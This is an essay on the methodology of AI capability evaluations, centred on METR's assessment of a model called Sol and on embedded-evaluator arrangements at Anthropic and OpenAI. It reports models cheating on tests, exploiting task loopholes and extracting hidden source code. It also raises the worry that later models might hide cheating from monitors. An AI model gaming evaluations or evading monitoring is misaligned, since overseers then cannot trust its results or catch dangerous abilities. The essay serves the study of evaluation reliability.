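A spurious success is a pass that a model gets without doing the task the evaluator meant to set. It adds a second error to the one in the formula for failed attempts. Let s be the probability that a model without the ability passes anyway. As before, p is the prior probability of the ability and d is the power of the attempt, here the chance that a capable model passes:

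P(capable | pass) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)s)

When models can pass only by luck, s is often small, but cheating can make it large. Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 models have an ability and that an honest attempt reveals it nine times in ten. Suppose also that every model, capable or not, cheats its way to a pass on 40% of tests. If the evaluator counts all passes, 282 capable models and 280 incapable ones pass, so a model that passes has only about a 50% chance of having the ability.

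If the evaluator detects every cheat and marks it as a failure, every remaining pass is genuine. But capable models that cheated also count as failures, which lowers d from 0.9 to 0.54. A model that fails then has a 16% probability of being capable, compared with 4% if no model had cheated. The strict rule therefore makes failures less reliable as evidence, and safety decisions usually depend on failures. Discarding the cheats instead of counting them as failures brings the probability back to 4%, but only because cheating in this example is unrelated to ability.

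An evaluator could learn more by closing the loopholes and running the tasks again, since a model that can't cheat has to do the work or fail. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, it had already changed or removed some tasks that were easy to exploit. But each new model may find loopholes that earlier models missed, and evaluators may not have time to fix them before a release.

Whether a success is spurious also depends on what the evaluator is trying to measure. Extracting hidden source code from a test environment is no evidence that a model can write the program it was asked for. But an evaluator measuring hacking ability should count it as a success, because it is good evidence that the model can find weaknesses in software.

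### How METR reached a conclusion

METR disavowed all three figures but still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. METR based these conclusions on scores from other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

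Someone who follows Collins could call this the experimenter's regress, because METR expected a model close to the trend, got a number far above it, and concluded that the measurement had gone wrong. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares Sol's results to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. We would blame the scale because we already know roughly what a person weighs, but METR was testing Sol to find out what it could do.

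METR's reasons for rejecting the measurement were better than that comparison suggests. Its reviewers had found specific exploits in the runs, which they could recognise without knowing Sol's true horizon. The warning about results above 16 hours had been on METR's website for seven weeks. METR also refused to endorse 11.3 hours, a figure that fitted its expectations fairly well. An evaluator who kept whatever agreed with the trend would have accepted it. Rejecting the measurement was ordinary criticism of an experiment, of the kind Franklin describes in the case of Weber's computer program.

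The claim that Sol was not far ahead of other models is harder to defend, because it depends more on what METR expected. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Doubling that every 131 days (METR's estimate for the period since 2023) gives a rough projection of about 25 hours by late June, and 270 hours about 15 months after that.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons of individual models were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3, but it would shift Sol and other models together, so it matters little when comparing them. If stronger people worked on the harder tasks, the doubling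 time itself might change, but the analysis could not test for this bias.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Even if time horizons have doubled steadily in the past, the next doubling may not be as hard as the last.

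Even a well-measured trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, which is what a safety evaluation most needs to catch. In January 2026, Cotra used the trend to forecast that the best model's time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about half that, and she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

The other benchmarks are better evidence, because a large jump in ability should have raised those scores too, provided they still had room to rise. But they came from the developer and could share some of the faults of METR's test, such as exploitable tasks or a poor harness. Sol's weak result in Epoch AI's later test of invention also fits METR's conclusion. Neither source depends on the accuracy of Sol's time horizon. But METR's long tasks contributed little to its conclusion, which came mainly from evidence it could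 have had without running them.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because if monitoring could detect this behaviour, it would probably also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating is therefore as ambiguous as a failed attempt at elicitation, since the models may be cheating less or hiding it better. To find out which, evaluators would need to examine the company's training and monitoring, which METR considers impossible in a traditional pre-release evaluation.

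### Learning from the people who built the model

Besides the finished model, OpenAI had given METR access to Sol's unedited reasoning, a second version that METR calls "railfree", and the guide to setting up Codex. Such a guide can help outsiders avoid basic mistakes, but they can't learn from it the kind of know-how that the Glasgow physicists had to go to Moscow for.

AI companies have since begun letting evaluators work inside them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model comes too late, because some of the worst risks arise while the company is still developing the model and using it internally. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar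 pledge.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. The stated aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. The team has company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, cautions that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

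A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms of the others.

| Evaluator | Company | Staff and length | What it examines |
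|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Risks from the company's models and practices |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on site | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating |
| METR | OpenAI | – | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of training by reward, and the systems that monitor models |
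| Goodfire | OpenAI | – | What happens inside models during training |

These evaluators could learn how a company's staff get the best out of a model. But OpenAI's pilots mostly concern how models behave and how well the company monitors them, not the limit of what the models can do. METR's terms come closest to covering elicitation. Within the chosen training run, they let METR set its own priorities, test versions of the model from different stages of training and design its own elicitation experiments.

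The restrictions on publishing matter because much tacit knowledge passes through conversation. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how any removal limits its conclusions. METR had weaker rights with Sol. OpenAI's legal team had to approve METR's report and could have blocked conclusions based on private information, although METR says the review did not change any conclusions.

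NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's programme as apparently much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the terms fall short of the pledge. Gyges (2026) also questions the arrangement at Anthropic in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and that the two are too closely tied for METR to count as independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. Contact with a company lets evaluators pick up its skill, but can also make it harder for them to judge its work.

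The first results from Anthropic appeared in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't check whether it supports the conclusions. Much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even researchers at METR and Anthropic with access to it were unsure how to put it together.
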